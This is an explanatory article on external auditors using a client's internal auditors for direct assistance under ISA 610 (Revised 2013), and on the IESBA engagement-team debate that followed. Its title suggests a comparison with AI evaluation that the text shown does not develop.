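# Direct assistance: external auditors using a client's internal audit staff, and AI evaluators using developers' staff

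## What direct assistance is and why it raises a question of independence

In a financial audit, direct assistance means that the external auditor, the outside firm that gives an opinion on a company's financial statements, uses the company's employees to carry out part of the audit. These employees come from the internal audit function, the department that checks the company's governance, risk management and controls. They work under the external auditor's direction, supervision and review. International standards permit direct assistance under conditions, but several countries forbid it on the grounds that people who work for a company are not independent of it. A similar question of independence arises when an outside body testing an AI model lets the developer's employees do some of the testing.

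Suppose a manufacturer keeps a list of unpaid invoices sorted by age, because customers are least likely to pay the oldest ones. To check that the list is accurate, the external auditor picks sixty invoices from it and asks one of the company's internal auditors to find each one, compare its date and amount with the list, and write down every mismatch. She then reads his notes, looks up six of the invoices herself, and puts the notes in the audit file. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) gives nearly the same task as an example of acceptable direct assistance in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). The checking is routine, but regulators disagree about it because the internal auditor works for the manufacturer.

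### Whom the two kinds of auditor serve

Investors buy shares and banks make loans based on figures prepared by a company's own managers, who have obvious reasons to prefer flattering ones. Investors and banks cannot inspect the books themselves, but an external auditor's opinion gives them some assurance that the figures are sound. In its *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2023), the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) counts investors and the public among those who benefit from reliable company reporting.

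Internal auditors write for people inside the company, mainly its managers and board of directors. They test whether controls work, such as a rule that a second person must approve each invoice. They also look for fraud, check that the company obeys the law and its own policies, and judge whether it operates efficiently.

Internal auditors examine the work of managers, so their independence depends heavily on whom they report to. Under the older standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global body, the head of internal audit had a dual reporting line, with direct access to senior management and the board. The current standards, as the Chartered IIA in Britain quotes them, call for direct accountability to the board. "Board" here can mean an audit committee, and according to the IIA (2024), a board typically includes people from outside management. If internal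 auditors report to management instead, the IAASB sees a significant threat to internal audit's objectivity unless other arrangements compensate for it.

The company pays both its internal auditors and, through the audit fee, its external auditor, so payment alone does not distinguish them. But an internal auditor usually has one employer, who sets his salary and can promote or dismiss him. An external firm has other clients and must follow rules that limit its ties to each of them.

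### Three ways in which company staff contribute to an audit

Company staff contribute to every external audit, and most of this work is uncontroversial. Accounts clerks prepare records, find the invoices that the external auditor asks for, and explain how the filing system works, while the external auditor does the testing.

Internal auditors may also have tested invoices months earlier for their own programme. They chose the sample, did the checks and reported to the audit committee. If their department is objective, competent and systematic enough, the external auditor may use that work as evidence and do less testing herself. Auditors call this using the work of internal audit. The external auditor has to read the relevant reports and repeat some of the tests before she relies on the work.

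In direct assistance, the external auditor designs the test. For example, she decides that the list of unpaid invoices needs checking, sets the sample size and defines what counts as a mismatch. The internal auditor carries out her plan and gives her the results.

| What company staff do with the invoices | Who plans the test | Who performs it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare records: clerks fetch the sixty invoices | External auditor | External auditor | External auditor |
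| Internal audit work that the external auditor later uses: internal auditors test invoices for their own programme | Internal audit function | Internal auditors | Internal audit function, then the external auditor, who repeats part of it |
| Direct assistance: internal auditors check the sixty invoices for the external auditor | External auditor | Internal auditors | External auditor |

These categories are harder to separate in practice than in a table. A clerk who fetches documents is giving ordinary cooperation, but the IAASB's guidance on direct assistance covers a similar task. Under that guidance, internal auditors may assemble the information the external auditor needs when a customer's written reply disagrees with the books. Staff outside internal audit also do a lot of checking. A sales-ledger manager may go through the same list of invoices every month, but he runs the process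 he is checking, so the external auditor treats his review as one of the company's controls and tests whether it works.

According to IESBA's *Change to the Definition of “Engagement Team” in the Code of Ethics* (2013), most of those who accepted direct assistance when the IAASB consulted on it generally wanted tighter limits on it than on the use of internal audit's earlier work. Direct assistance gives the external auditor control of the plan, but an internal auditor who follows her instructions looks very much like a member of her team.

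### Independence and objectivity

An external auditor is independent of a company when it has no ties to the company that could influence, or appear to influence, its judgment. Objectivity, as the IAASB describes it, is the ability to do a task without letting bias, conflict of interest or the undue influence of others override professional judgment.

The internal auditor with the sixty invoices is still an employee of the manufacturer, even if he is entirely objective, has no friends in the sales department, owns no shares in the company and writes down every mismatch he finds. The Australian edition of the earlier standard, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2009), states that internal audit lacks the independence of an external auditor "irrespective of the degree of autonomy and objectivity" it has.

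Under the 2013 standard, an external auditor assessing an internal auditor's objectivity considers family and personal relationships, links to the department under examination, and significant financial interests in the company. The standard expressly excludes ordinary pay from those interests if it is on the same terms as that of colleagues of similar rank. A salaried employee can therefore pass the test of objectivity, although his employment rules out independence.

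Auditing rules demand independence as well as objectivity partly because outsiders can check independence more easily. An investor cannot observe whether the man who checked the invoices was fair-minded, but she can understand why it matters that the company employed him. IESBA's Code requires accountants to take such an outsider's view. They must consider whether a reasonable and informed third party would be likely to conclude that they meet the Code's principles and, where it applies, its independence requirement.

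Internal auditors also speak of their "independence", which can mislead. The Chartered IIA quotes a definition of the term as freedom from conditions that may impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work in an unbiased way. A department can meet that definition by reporting to the board and staying out of day-to-day operations, even though it remains part of the company.

### The engagement team and the self-review threat

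IESBA's Code requires the engagement team, the people who count as performing the audit, to be independent of the client. Before 2013, the Code defined the team as the partners and staff on the job and anyone else the firm engaged to perform assurance procedures, except external experts. The internal auditor in the example performs an audit procedure on the external auditor's orders. If that puts him on the team, the team includes someone who cannot be independent. Respondents raised this conflict with the IAASB, and in 2013 the IAASB and IESBA changed the definition to exclude internal auditors who give direct assistance.

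The internal auditor is also not bound by the IESBA Code, which sets the ethical rules for the external auditor. IESBA staff pointed this out when explaining why the safeguards for direct assistance belonged in the auditing standard. Any duties the internal auditor has towards the external audit must come from that standard, through the external auditor, or from his own profession.

A separate difficulty is the self-review threat, the risk that people judge their own or their colleagues' work too kindly. Suppose the internal auditor examined the manufacturer's system for recording invoices in the spring and told the board it was sound. In January he checks sixty invoices that went through that system, and every mismatch counts against his report. Even if he is honest, he may be too quick to dismiss a wrong date as a typing error.

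The IAASB illustrates the threat with the reverse case, in which an accounting firm provides internal audit services to a company and then audits its accounts. The firm's audit team may accept the internal audit results without evaluating them properly, or with less scepticism than it would apply to work by people outside the firm. For the same reason, the 2013 standard bars internal auditors from giving direct assistance on work that they have been involved in and that their department reports to management or the board.

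### Why auditors and companies want it, and the basic objection

The most obvious reason to use direct assistance is to save money. The company already pays its internal auditors a salary, while the external auditor's hours add to the audit fee. In its *Proposed International Standards on Auditing* (2010), a draft for public comment, the IAASB expected direct assistance to reduce the external auditor's work, most of all where the internal audit department is large and well established. Smaller companies typically have no separate internal audit department, so they don't have this option. Extra staff can also help the audit team finish sooner, which matters to a company with a set date for publishing its results.

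Internal auditors also know details of the company, such as which branch still uses the old billing system and who keeps the paper copies. When the IAASB began to revise the standard in 2009, one of the main issues listed on its project page, *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, was whether external auditors could use this knowledge to make their work more efficient and effective.

These attractions are hard to separate from the problem of independence. The internal auditor knows the company because he works there. The savings go to the company under audit, so it has a reason to press for more direct assistance than the external auditor would choose. A respondent to IESBA warned of such pressure over fees, and in 2010 the IAASB had already proposed, for much the same reason, that the external auditor alone should decide. The basic objection is that people who rely on the opinion suppose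 someone independent of the company examined its accounts, when nobody independent examined most of the sixty invoices.

The IAASB accepted in 2010 that direct assistance could threaten the external auditor's independence, "in fact or perceived". It held that direction, supervision and review should reduce the actual threats to an acceptable level. How much review reduces them depends on how much of the work the external auditor repeats. If the internal auditor left one mismatch out of his notes and the external auditor looks up six of the sixty invoices at random, she has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If he left out five, her chance of finding at least one is about 42 percent. Checking more invoices improves her chances but uses up more of the saving from direct assistance. Review does even less to reduce perceived threats, because investors who read the audit opinion do not see the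 review.

### Who writes the rules, and what the earlier standard left open

Two international boards set the rules that bear on direct assistance. The IAASB writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which cover how to conduct an audit, so it decides whether and how an external auditor may hand over a procedure to the client's internal auditors. IESBA writes the ethics Code, which includes the rules on who must be independent. IESBA counts more than 130 jurisdictions that adopt, use or refer to the Code, including 18 of the G20 economies. It published a new edition of its handbook in October 2025 (IESBA, *Now Available*, 2025).

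Neither board can make law. Governments, national standard-setters and professional bodies decide whether to adopt the international texts and how to enforce them. In Australia, the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), a statutory body, issues auditing standards with legal force. A country may also set stricter rules than the international boards. When it published the final text, the IAASB (2013) stressed that the standard neither requires nor encourages direct assistance and does not override national law. ACCA's *Can internal auditors be used to provide direct assistance*, a guide from an accountants' professional body, advises auditors to check the local rules first. It gives the United Kingdom as an example of a country that bans direct assistance. The AUASB (2013) also adopted a ban, saying it did so to preserve auditor independence.

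Before 2013 the international standard gave no guidance on direct assistance. The version of ISA 610 that the IAASB issued in October 2008 said only that it did not cover internal auditors giving the external auditor direct assistance, and the AUASB repeated the sentence a year later. Auditors could read it as disapproval or as a sign that the board had not addressed the matter. National practice did not settle which reading was right, because direct assistance was common in many jurisdictions and unlawful in others. In July 2010 the IAASB concluded that leaving its intention unclear was not in the public interest, and it proposed to permit direct assistance within limits.

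## What the 2013 international standard allows and forbids

The IAASB tightened the conditions for direct assistance between its 2010 draft and the final text of March 2013. The draft named only two kinds of work that internal auditors could not do, and relied mainly on direction, supervision and review for the rest. The final standard contains four prohibitions and requires two written agreements, and the external auditor must check some of the work against the original documents. These rules apply to audits of periods ending on or after 15 December 2014, a year after the rest of the standard took effect. New Zealand's edition, the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 610 (Revised 2013)*, lists amendments to only two explanatory paragraphs by June 2020, neither of them about direct assistance.

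Under paragraphs 26 to 37 of the standard, an external auditor makes a series of decisions, several of which can rule out direct assistance. The *Implementation Guide to Standard on Auditing (SA) 610(Revised)* (2018), in which India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI) explains a nearly identical national standard, groups the process into three steps. The auditor decides whether she can use the client's internal auditors, then decides what work to give them, and then obtains the required agreements and supervises the work.

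### The law and who counts as an internal auditor

If national law forbids direct assistance, the external auditor cannot use it. She still complies with the international standards, which never require direct assistance. When she audits a corporate group, she also has to consider whether the ban applies to the component auditors, who audit the group's parts, and tell them if it does.

Where the law allows direct assistance, an external auditor may use only internal auditors for it. According to the IAASB, whether people count as internal auditors depends on the nature of their department's activities, its competence, how well its position in the company protects its objectivity, and whether it works systematically, with its own quality control. Job titles are not enough to identify them, because a company may give the department another name or hire an outside firm to do its work.

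Under paragraph 10, similar checks by people elsewhere in the company, such as the sales-ledger manager's monthly review, count only as internal controls. This is because, according to explanatory paragraph A3, people with operational or managerial duties would ordinarily face threats to their objectivity that keep them out of the internal audit function.

If the manufacturer's internal audit department is short of people and the sales-ledger manager offers to look up the sixty invoices himself, the external auditor cannot use him as an assistant. Even if he knows the ledger better than anyone else, he supervises the clerks who entered the invoices, so every mismatch he reported would reflect on his own office. The IAASB applies the same rule to an owner-manager who personally monitors the accounts.

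### The individual's objectivity and competence

The external auditor next assesses each internal auditor who would assist her. She has to ask him about interests and relationships that might threaten his objectivity, such as a sister who runs credit control or a recent job in the sales-ledger office. She also considers his department's position, including whether the board oversees its pay and hiring and whether managers restrict what internal auditors may tell her. ICAI advises her to check this by reading the internal auditors' letter of appointment, which states the scope of their work, who appointed them and to whom they report. It also recommends an independent background check on the internal audit function.

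The external auditor may not use an internal auditor if the threats to his objectivity are significant. The IAASB does not define "significant", so she has to judge whether they are. If he is testing sales invoices, a cousin in the payroll office is probably not a significant threat, but a sister in charge of credit control almost certainly is.

The 2010 draft excluded an internal auditor with "a low degree of objectivity", a state of mind that nobody can observe directly. The final wording focuses instead on threats to objectivity, such as a relative or a recent job, that an outsider has some chance of discovering. The external auditor still depends a good deal on the internal auditor's honest answers, and may never learn of a concealed tie to the department under examination.

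The external auditor separately assesses whether the internal auditor is competent for the particular task, based on his training in auditing, his experience and qualifications, and his knowledge of the accounting rules the company follows. An internal auditor who has spent ten years on warehouse safety may not know how to test a list of unpaid invoices. The external auditor may not use someone who lacks the skill for the task or whose objectivity is under significant threat, however well he meets the other condition.

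Under paragraph 35, the external auditor must stay alert for signs that her first assessment of the internal auditor no longer holds. If he mentions in the second week that he has applied for a job under the sales director, she must reconsider whether to let him test sales.

### Work that the external auditor may not hand over

Even a suitable person may not do everything. Paragraph 30 contains the four prohibitions below. The examples apply them to the manufacturer.

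| Internal auditors may not carry out procedures that... | Example |
|---|---|
| involve significant judgments in the audit | Deciding whether the manufacturer is likely to stay in business |
| relate to higher-risk matters and need more than limited judgment | Judging whether the manufacturer has set aside enough for customers who will not pay |
| relate to work in which they took part and which their department has reported, or will report, to management or the board | Retesting the approval of invoices, on which they reported in the spring |
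| relate to the external auditor's own decisions about internal audit or direct assistance | Assessing whether a colleague is objective enough to assist |

Significant judgments include assessing the risk of errors in the accounts, evaluating important estimates, and deciding whether the notes to the accounts disclose enough and whether the auditors have done enough testing. The external auditor therefore has to decide whether checking sixty invoices is enough, although an internal auditor can look them up.

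The second prohibition applies only when a task involves both a higher risk of error and more than limited judgment, so an internal auditor may do mechanical work in a high-risk area. In 2010 the IAASB had explained that it built the rules around judgment because, even where the risk is significant, some of the work takes little judgment and still yields useful evidence. The external auditor may also assign a moderately difficult task in a low-risk area, but she must consider how much judgment it involves when she decides how closely to supervise. ICAI is stricter and advises auditors to assign only work with minimal judgment, few assumptions and no significant estimates.

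The IAASB considers significant judgments, and judgment-heavy work in high-risk areas, too important for internal auditors to do, whatever the safeguards. It bans them from retesting reported work and from helping to evaluate internal audit because of the self-review threat, the risk in judging one's own work. The ban on retesting could rule out many tasks in a company with a busy internal audit department, because it also covers work on which the department has yet to report. But it applies only to work with which the internal auditors "have been involved", which seems to let a colleague who took no part in the original review retest the same invoices. That colleague would not be judging his own work, but he might hesitate to embarrass a coworker.

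In ICAI's examples, internal auditors may match tax payment slips to the ledger, document the samples chosen for testing, or check whether differences between figures stay within a threshold set by the external auditor. They may not judge whether goodwill has lost value, estimate the useful life of machinery or decide whether one company controls another. A few of the tasks ICAI permits seem less clearly allowed under the standard. For example, ICAI would let internal auditors test the design of the company's controls, which is the sort of work internal audit departments report on for their own purposes. If a department has reported on that work or plans to, the ban on reported work would exclude the internal auditors who took part in it from doing the test.

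The IAASB names three more things that the external auditor should handle without internal auditors. One is the discussion of fraud risks, in which the audit team considers where and how someone might falsify the accounts. An internal auditor who took part would learn where the team intends to look, and his own managers may be among the suspects. He may still tell the team what he knows. The IAASB's 2025 fraud standard, *ISA 240 (Revised)*, suggests asking internal auditors whether they are aware of managers overriding controls and whether managers responded properly to earlier findings about fraud. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

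The internal auditor also may not help decide which unannounced procedures to perform, such as a surprise count of the stock at one warehouse. If the external auditor asks him to help carry one out, he learns of it beforehand, and it will be a surprise only if he keeps it to himself.

The remaining exclusion covers external confirmations, which are requests the auditor sends to outsiders such as customers or banks. She might ask a customer to tell her directly how much it owes the manufacturer. The reply is valuable because nobody at the manufacturer has handled it. The IAASB mentions falsified or altered confirmations in its fraud standard as a way of inventing cash balances. So the external auditor keeps control of the requests and evaluates the results herself.

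### The ageing of debts and the provision for bad ones

The standard gives an example about receivables, the money that customers owe the company. Some customers will never pay, so the company deducts an allowance called a provision from the total, often calculated from the age of the debts. In the example, the external auditor considers the valuation of receivables a higher-risk area. She may still let an internal auditor check that the age of each debt is listed correctly, but she may not let him evaluate whether the provision is adequate, because that takes more than limited judgment.

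An invented example shows how the two tasks connect. In this example, the manufacturer sets aside 1 percent of debts less than 30 days old and 50 percent of debts older than 90 days. A customer has owed $400,000 for 120 days, so the provision for that invoice should be $200,000. If the list wrongly shows the invoice as 20 days old, the provision falls to $4,000 and the company's profit before tax rises by $196,000. The internal auditor's task is mechanical, even when this much money depends on it. He compares the date on the invoice with the list and writes down the error.

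No document shows whether 50 percent is the right rate. Perhaps the manufacturer collected two thirds of its old debts last year, but its biggest customer has since closed two factories. An internal auditor who thought the provision too small would have to contradict the finance director with only his own opinion as support, whereas in a disagreement about an invoice's age he could point to the date.

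The internal auditor's work on the dates is also easier to review, because the external auditor can check it by looking up some of the invoices. She could check his opinion on the provision only by weighing the evidence and forming her own, which is the work he was supposed to save her.

The division is less clear than the example suggests. Suppose the sales office cancelled the old invoice and issued a new one for the same goods, dated 20 days ago. The date on the new invoice agrees with the list, so an internal auditor who does exactly what the external auditor asked will record a match. To catch the problem, he has to notice that the goods left the warehouse four months earlier and wonder why. A careful external auditor would instruct him to trace reissued invoices to the original delivery note, but she has to think of this when she designs the test.

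### How much assistance is too much

An external auditor could obey every rule about individual tasks and still hand over most of the routine work. Paragraph 32 therefore requires her to consider whether the direct assistance, together with the earlier internal audit work she plans to use, would still leave her sufficiently involved in an audit for which she alone is responsible. If she already relies on internal audit's tests of controls at eight of the manufacturer's ten branches, using two internal auditors to work on the invoices at head office may be excessive. The same help would be unremarkable if she had tested the branches herself.

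The IAASB set no numerical limit on direct assistance, whether in hours, staff or share of the evidence. It acknowledged that excessive use may affect perceptions of the audit's independence, however well the work is supervised.

The external auditor must also tell the board, or whichever body oversees the company's management, about the nature and extent of the assistance she plans, so that they reach a mutual understanding that it is not excessive. This was a change from 2010, when the IAASB stressed that she should not have to defend her decision to the board or seek its approval. The final rule gives the board a chance to object to too much assistance, but does not oblige her to accept more than she wants.

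How well this works depends on the board. A conscientious audit committee may ask why company employees are doing so much of an external audit. But in many companies it also approves or recommends the audit fee, so it may welcome the saving.

### Agreements, supervision and records

Before the work starts, the external auditor needs two written agreements. An authorised representative of the company promises that the internal auditors may follow her instructions and that the company will not interfere in their work for her. The internal auditors promise to keep specific matters confidential as she instructs and to tell her of any threat to their objectivity. ICAI notes that she needs no such agreement from the company when she only uses internal audit's earlier work. During direct assistance, the internal auditor reports to her, but his usual superior still controls his salary and next assignment.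 The company's promise is meant to stop that superior from interfering.

The external auditor then directs, supervises and reviews the work, and she must take into account that the internal auditors are not independent of the client. The IAASB expects her to supervise them differently and more extensively than her own team. For instance, she may remind them to bring her any accounting problems they come across. She needs to supervise more closely when the work involves more judgment, the risk of error is higher, or the threat to the internal auditors' objectivity is greater.

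In her review, the external auditor must check some of the internal auditor's work against the underlying evidence, which means comparing the invoices with the list herself. From his notes alone, she could find gaps and contradictions, but she couldn't tell a neatly written false result from a true one.

Finally, the external auditor's file must contain her assessment of each internal auditor, her reasons for the amount and kind of work she gave them, the two agreements and the internal auditors' working papers. It must also show who reviewed the work, when, and how extensively. ICAI explains that the working papers are useful because she is solely responsible for the opinion and may one day have to prove to a court or an authority that she did enough to support it. Under Indian law, an internal auditor who is a chartered accountant may need the client's consent before he hands over his papers.

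The IAASB staff paper *Using the Work of Internal Auditors (Including Direct Assistance)* (2013) records that the new definition of the engagement team excluded internal auditors only if the external auditor complied with the standard. An external auditor who skipped the checking or the agreements therefore also lost the right to rely on that exclusion. The newer definition in the IAASB's *Definition of Engagement Team* (2022) still excludes internal auditors who give direct assistance. The IAASB's reason is that team members have to perform audit procedures on the internal auditors' work.

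### How much rechecking reveals

The standard requires the external auditor to check back to the evidence for "some of the work", without setting a sample size. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number she chooses. Suppose the internal auditor checks 1,000 invoices, and she picks 30 of them at random and checks them again. Let p be the proportion of his results that are wrong. A single recheck then has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a correct result. The chance that all 30 do so is about (1 − p)^30, and the chance that she meets at least one wrong result is about 1 − (1 − p)^30. (The exact chances are slightly higher, because she does not pick the same invoice twice.)

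| Wrong results among the 1,000 | Chance that 30 rechecks include at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 (10 percent) | 96 percent |
| 20 (2 percent) | 45 percent |
| 10 (1 percent) | 26 percent |
| 1 (0.1 percent) | 3 percent |

Thirty rechecks are very likely to expose an internal auditor who is careless or dishonest on a large scale, but more often than not they will miss one who gets 2 percent of the results wrong. The external auditor would need to recheck about 150 invoices to have a 95 percent chance of catching him. Twenty wrong results may not matter if the invoices are small, but one of them could be for the $400,000 invoice from the earlier example.

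She can improve her chances by choosing invoices where an error would do the most damage. If all twenty wrong results were among the 100 largest invoices, and she drew her thirty from those, she would almost certainly find at least one, but she would find none if they were all among the smaller invoices. Mixing large invoices with randomly chosen ones gives her some chance of finding a wrong result in either case.

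After finding one wrong result, she still does not know how many others there are, so she would have to extend the recheck or repeat the whole test. Careless mistakes should sometimes make the manufacturer look worse than it is, so if every mistake makes it look better, she has reason to suspect bias.

### Problems that rechecking cannot find

The calculation applies only to errors that remain visible in the documents. If the internal auditor left a mismatch out of his notes, the external auditor will still see it if she happens to pick that invoice. She can't find something he saw or heard that left no trace. A clerk may have told him that a customer disputes a debt, or he may have seen forty empty crates at the stock count on 31 December. If he kept quiet about either, she won't discover it when she reviews his notes in January, because the remark was never written down and the crates are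 gone.

Rechecking also fails when documents are forged. If someone in the sales office invented both the sale and the invoice, the internal and external auditors will both find that the false invoice matches the false list. In its fraud standard, the IAASB warns that collusion may lead an auditor to find false evidence persuasive, and that schemes may involve deliberately failing to record transactions. A test that starts from a list of invoices will not reveal those missing transactions.

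These problems also arise when the external auditor sends a junior from her own firm, who might miss the forgery or forget to mention what the clerk told him. But the junior has no colleagues at the manufacturer to protect, and the finance director does not decide whether he is promoted. An internal auditor knows the business, so he may recognise a suspicious invoice sooner, but he has more to lose by pointing it out. The external auditor cannot tell by rechecking his work whether he held back for that reason.

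The written agreements help only in part. The company promises not to interfere with the internal auditor's work, but it gains if he overlooks something, and the external auditor will not hear what his manager tells him in private. He may favor the company without being told to, since he will go back to working for it after the audit. The signed promise does at least make interference a clear breach, and he can cite it if a manager pressures him.

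Advance knowledge of the audit plan is harder still to undo. The internal auditor has to know which invoices are in the sample to do his work. If he compares figures against a threshold, he also learns how large a discrepancy can be before the external auditor investigates it. A manager who obtained that information could correct the papers for the chosen invoices before anyone looked at them, or keep a false entry just below the threshold. The external auditor would then recheck the sample and find everything in order. The internal auditor promises to keep secret the specific matters she names, so she has to anticipate what would be useful to someone with something to hide.

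The external auditor can limit the damage by giving the internal auditor the invoice numbers on the morning of the test and telling him nothing else about the plan. She can also test a second sample herself, using invoices he has never seen. Both precautions take time, and the second requires her to repeat some of the work she borrowed him to do.

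## The dispute over whether borrowed staff belong to the audit team

Rechecking and signed agreements can make an internal auditor's work more reliable, but the manufacturer still employs him. If critics of the IAASB's proposal were right that he belonged to the engagement team, an external auditor could break IESBA's Code by following the new auditing standard. The two boards took more than two years to settle the matter.

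### From the first draft to the final votes

The IAASB had last revised ISA 610 in 1994. When it redrafted the standard in a clearer style in 2008, several respondents said that the work of internal audit departments and their dealings with external auditors had changed in the meantime. The board approved a revision project in March 2009. By September, according to its project history, the list of issues included direct assistance and the national laws that might affect it. The board published a draft in July 2010 and took comments until 15 November.

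Many respondents agreed that an international standard should cover direct assistance, but some pointed out an apparent conflict with the ethics code. IESBA set up a task force to study the problem and, as a result of its work, recommended changes to the auditing standard. One was the rule that the external auditor and the client's board must agree that the planned assistance is not excessive. IESBA also concluded that it needed to change its own definition of the engagement team.

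The IAASB finished the wording at its December 2011 meeting but decided to withhold the part on direct assistance until IESBA had resolved the ethical question (IAASB, 2011). It released the rest of the standard in March 2012, so for a year the revised ISA 610 had new rules on using internal audit's earlier work but none on direct assistance.

IESBA published its proposed definition in February 2012 and asked for comments by 31 May. The IAASB had already agreed on a text that permitted direct assistance, so IESBA asked only whether the definition fitted that text.

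The replies still delayed the vote. Leaders of the two boards' task forces met representatives of one regulatory respondent to discuss its concerns. In December 2012 both boards agreed on small amendments, but IESBA (2012) postponed its decision until it had consulted its advisory group. That group held a teleconference on 21 January 2013. The IESBA CAG (2013) meeting page lists a paper showing where the standard dealt with comments from IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators.

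On 31 January, all 16 of the IESBA members present, out of 18, voted for the definition. The IAASB approved the rules on direct assistance at its meeting in Brussels in mid-February, and the boards published both texts on 19 March. The IAASB's task force regarded the changes made since December 2011 as fine-tuning and saw no need for another consultation. The letters of 2012 had therefore changed some wording but had not reopened the decision to permit direct assistance. *ASA 610 (Revised 2013), ASA 315 (Revised) and Conforming Amendments* (2013), by the staff of Australia's AUASB, notes that on the day the Brussels meeting opened, Britain's audit regulator announced that it now intended to ban the practice.

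### Who supported the new definition

IESBA received 46 responses. Its staff counted 37 as supportive, 4 as raising concerns and 5 as opposed. IESBA's October 2012 paper groups the responses by type of respondent.

| Respondents | Supportive | Some concerns | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional accountancy bodies | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Audit firms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulators and public authorities | 1 | 1 | 2 |
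| Other professional organisations | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals and others | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 4 | 5 |

The six firms were BDO, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC. They had a practical reason to favour the change, because it removed the risk that a firm using direct assistance would breach the Code.

Regulators were much less enthusiastic. Ireland's Chartered Accountants Regulatory Board supported the definition, IOSCO had concerns, and Spain's accounting and auditing institute, ICAC, opposed it. So did a group of eleven European audit regulators, from the Czech Republic, France, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain and Switzerland. The staff counted their joint letter as one response. Counting each of the eleven separately, and Spain only once, raises the number of opponents from five to fourteen. The same method could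 also raise the number of supporters, since the European accountants' federation, FEE (2012), backed the change on behalf of 45 professional institutes in 33 countries.

In Spain, France and the Netherlands, the professional bodies supported the definition and the regulators opposed it. One explanation is that regulators worry more about how an audit looks to outsiders, while the accountants who perform audits know how routine much of the work is. Germany does not fit that pattern, because both of its professional bodies, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW) and the Wirtschaftsprüferkammer (WPK), opposed the definition. The German regulator was not among the eleven. The remaining opponent was anonymous, and IESBA lists that letter under the United States.

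The 37 favourable letters are weaker evidence of support for direct assistance itself, because a respondent could dislike the practice and still want the two rulebooks to agree. Writing for the US Government Accountability Office in *Proposed Change to the Definition of “Engagement Team”*, Dalkin (2012) gave consistency as the main reason for supporting the change. The IIA, which represents internal auditors, also supported the change but conceded that direct assistance "could be perceived as a conflict of interest".

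### Independence, regulation and fees

ICAC, the group of eleven and the two German bodies argued that direct assistance fundamentally conflicts with independence, because the staff who provide it are not independent of the client. ICAC added that the resulting conflict of interest was difficult or impossible to eliminate. A few respondents also saw no public interest in explicitly permitting the practice.

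The boards accepted that internal auditors are not independent. IESBA's staff reported in 2013 that the boards believed direction, supervision and review could confine direct assistance to suitable tasks and address the risks to audit quality. On the public interest, the boards relied on the IAASB's view that its silence had left auditors unsure whether it approved of direct assistance. That was a good reason to decide the question, but a ban would also have ended the uncertainty. Respondents to the 2010 draft had made a better argument for permission, which was that direct assistance was already established in some countries and a standard permitting it could also limit it there.

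The eleven regulators also argued that nobody regulates the competence and objectivity of internal auditors as strictly as those of external auditors. A junior from the audit firm who hides a mismatch to please a client breaks ethical rules that do not bind the manufacturer's internal auditor.

IESBA answered that the two boards had fully considered the internal auditors' objectivity and found the safeguards adequate. In effect, the external auditor has to vet each assistant herself, instead of the regulator doing it.

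The regulators also feared that a client could press the external auditor to use its staff in order to cut the audit fee. The IAASB had already left that decision to the auditor alone, and IESBA's explanation gives no other answer to the concern. The auditor can refuse if the client's finance director suggests lending her two more people, but he can still ask for a lower fee next year or invite another firm to bid.

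In *Proposed Change to the Definition of “Engagement Team”* (2012), APESB, the board that sets ethical standards for Australian accountants, supported the new wording but expected that permitting direct assistance would lead external auditors to use internal auditors more often. Direct assistance was rare in Australia at the time, so the board thought the international standard would introduce a risk where little existed.

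### Supervised like a member of the team

The group of eleven argued that it made no sense to exclude internal auditors from the team when the external auditor was supposed to direct, supervise and review their work as she does for ordinary members. IOSCO similarly asked whether IESBA had considered what the internal auditors do. If the manufacturer's internal auditor and a junior from the audit firm each look up thirty of the sixty invoices, an observer could not tell from their work which one belongs to the team.

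IESBA looked instead at internal auditors' relationship to the audit firm. In its 2012 draft for comment, *Proposed Change to the Definition of “Engagement Team”*, the board reasoned that internal auditors are not partners or staff of the firm, and that the firm does not engage them. On this view, they had never belonged to the team, and the new sentence only clarified this.

The argument depends on the word "engaged", and IDW thought it would exclude too many people from the audit team. The manufacturer employs the internal auditor, so the external firm engages him only indirectly, through its arrangement with the company. If indirect engagement does not count, a firm could hire a staffing agency, have the agency's workers test invoices, and claim that it had engaged none of them, so the independence rules would not cover them. IESBA rejected this reading as too literal. It explained that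 team members work under an employment contract or some other contractual arrangement with the firm, and it saw no need to be more specific because nobody else had read the word as IDW did. But IDW's reading was possible even if it was unusual, and a firm looking for a way around the rules would have had a reason to adopt it.

IDW found another loophole when a company buys internal audit services from the same accounting firm that audits its accounts. The firm's employees might count as part of the client's internal audit function and therefore fall outside the audit team, even while they work on the audit. IESBA replied that, under the Code, people who provide only internal audit services are performing a separate, non-audit service, but they would be on the audit team if they also did assurance work for the external audit. IESBA considered that combination unlikely because they would be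 reviewing their own results.

The German institute (IDW) also objected to the IAASB's definition of an internal audit function, which refers to "assurance and consulting activities". Taken literally, the definition leaves out a department that does no consulting, so the exclusion would not apply to its staff. IDW also feared that people in an ordinary monitoring unit close to management could qualify. IESBA's explanation of its decisions contains no specific reply to these criticisms.

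Some respondents wanted to exclude more people from the team. ACCA, for example, suggested excluding other employees who do work similar to internal audit, such as compliance staff. IESBA refused because only an internal audit function has the systematic approach and quality control that the auditing standard requires. FEE and the Danish and Spanish professional bodies argued that internal auditors are never on the team, whether or not they give direct assistance, so the definition did not need to mention ISA 610. IESBA kept the reference because it pointed to the conditions for using internal auditors.

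The final wording went further than the draft to avoid endorsing direct assistance. IOSCO had asked IESBA to make clear that it was helping auditors in countries where direct assistance is lawful, without implying that the practice is appropriate, and IESBA agreed. The 2013 definition excludes internal auditors only "when the external auditor complies with the requirements of ISA 610", with a footnote that national law may forbid direct assistance. ISA 610 already included this point about national law, but according to the IAASB's staff, the footnote was critical to IESBA's acceptance of the definition.

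### Whether listed companies need stricter rules

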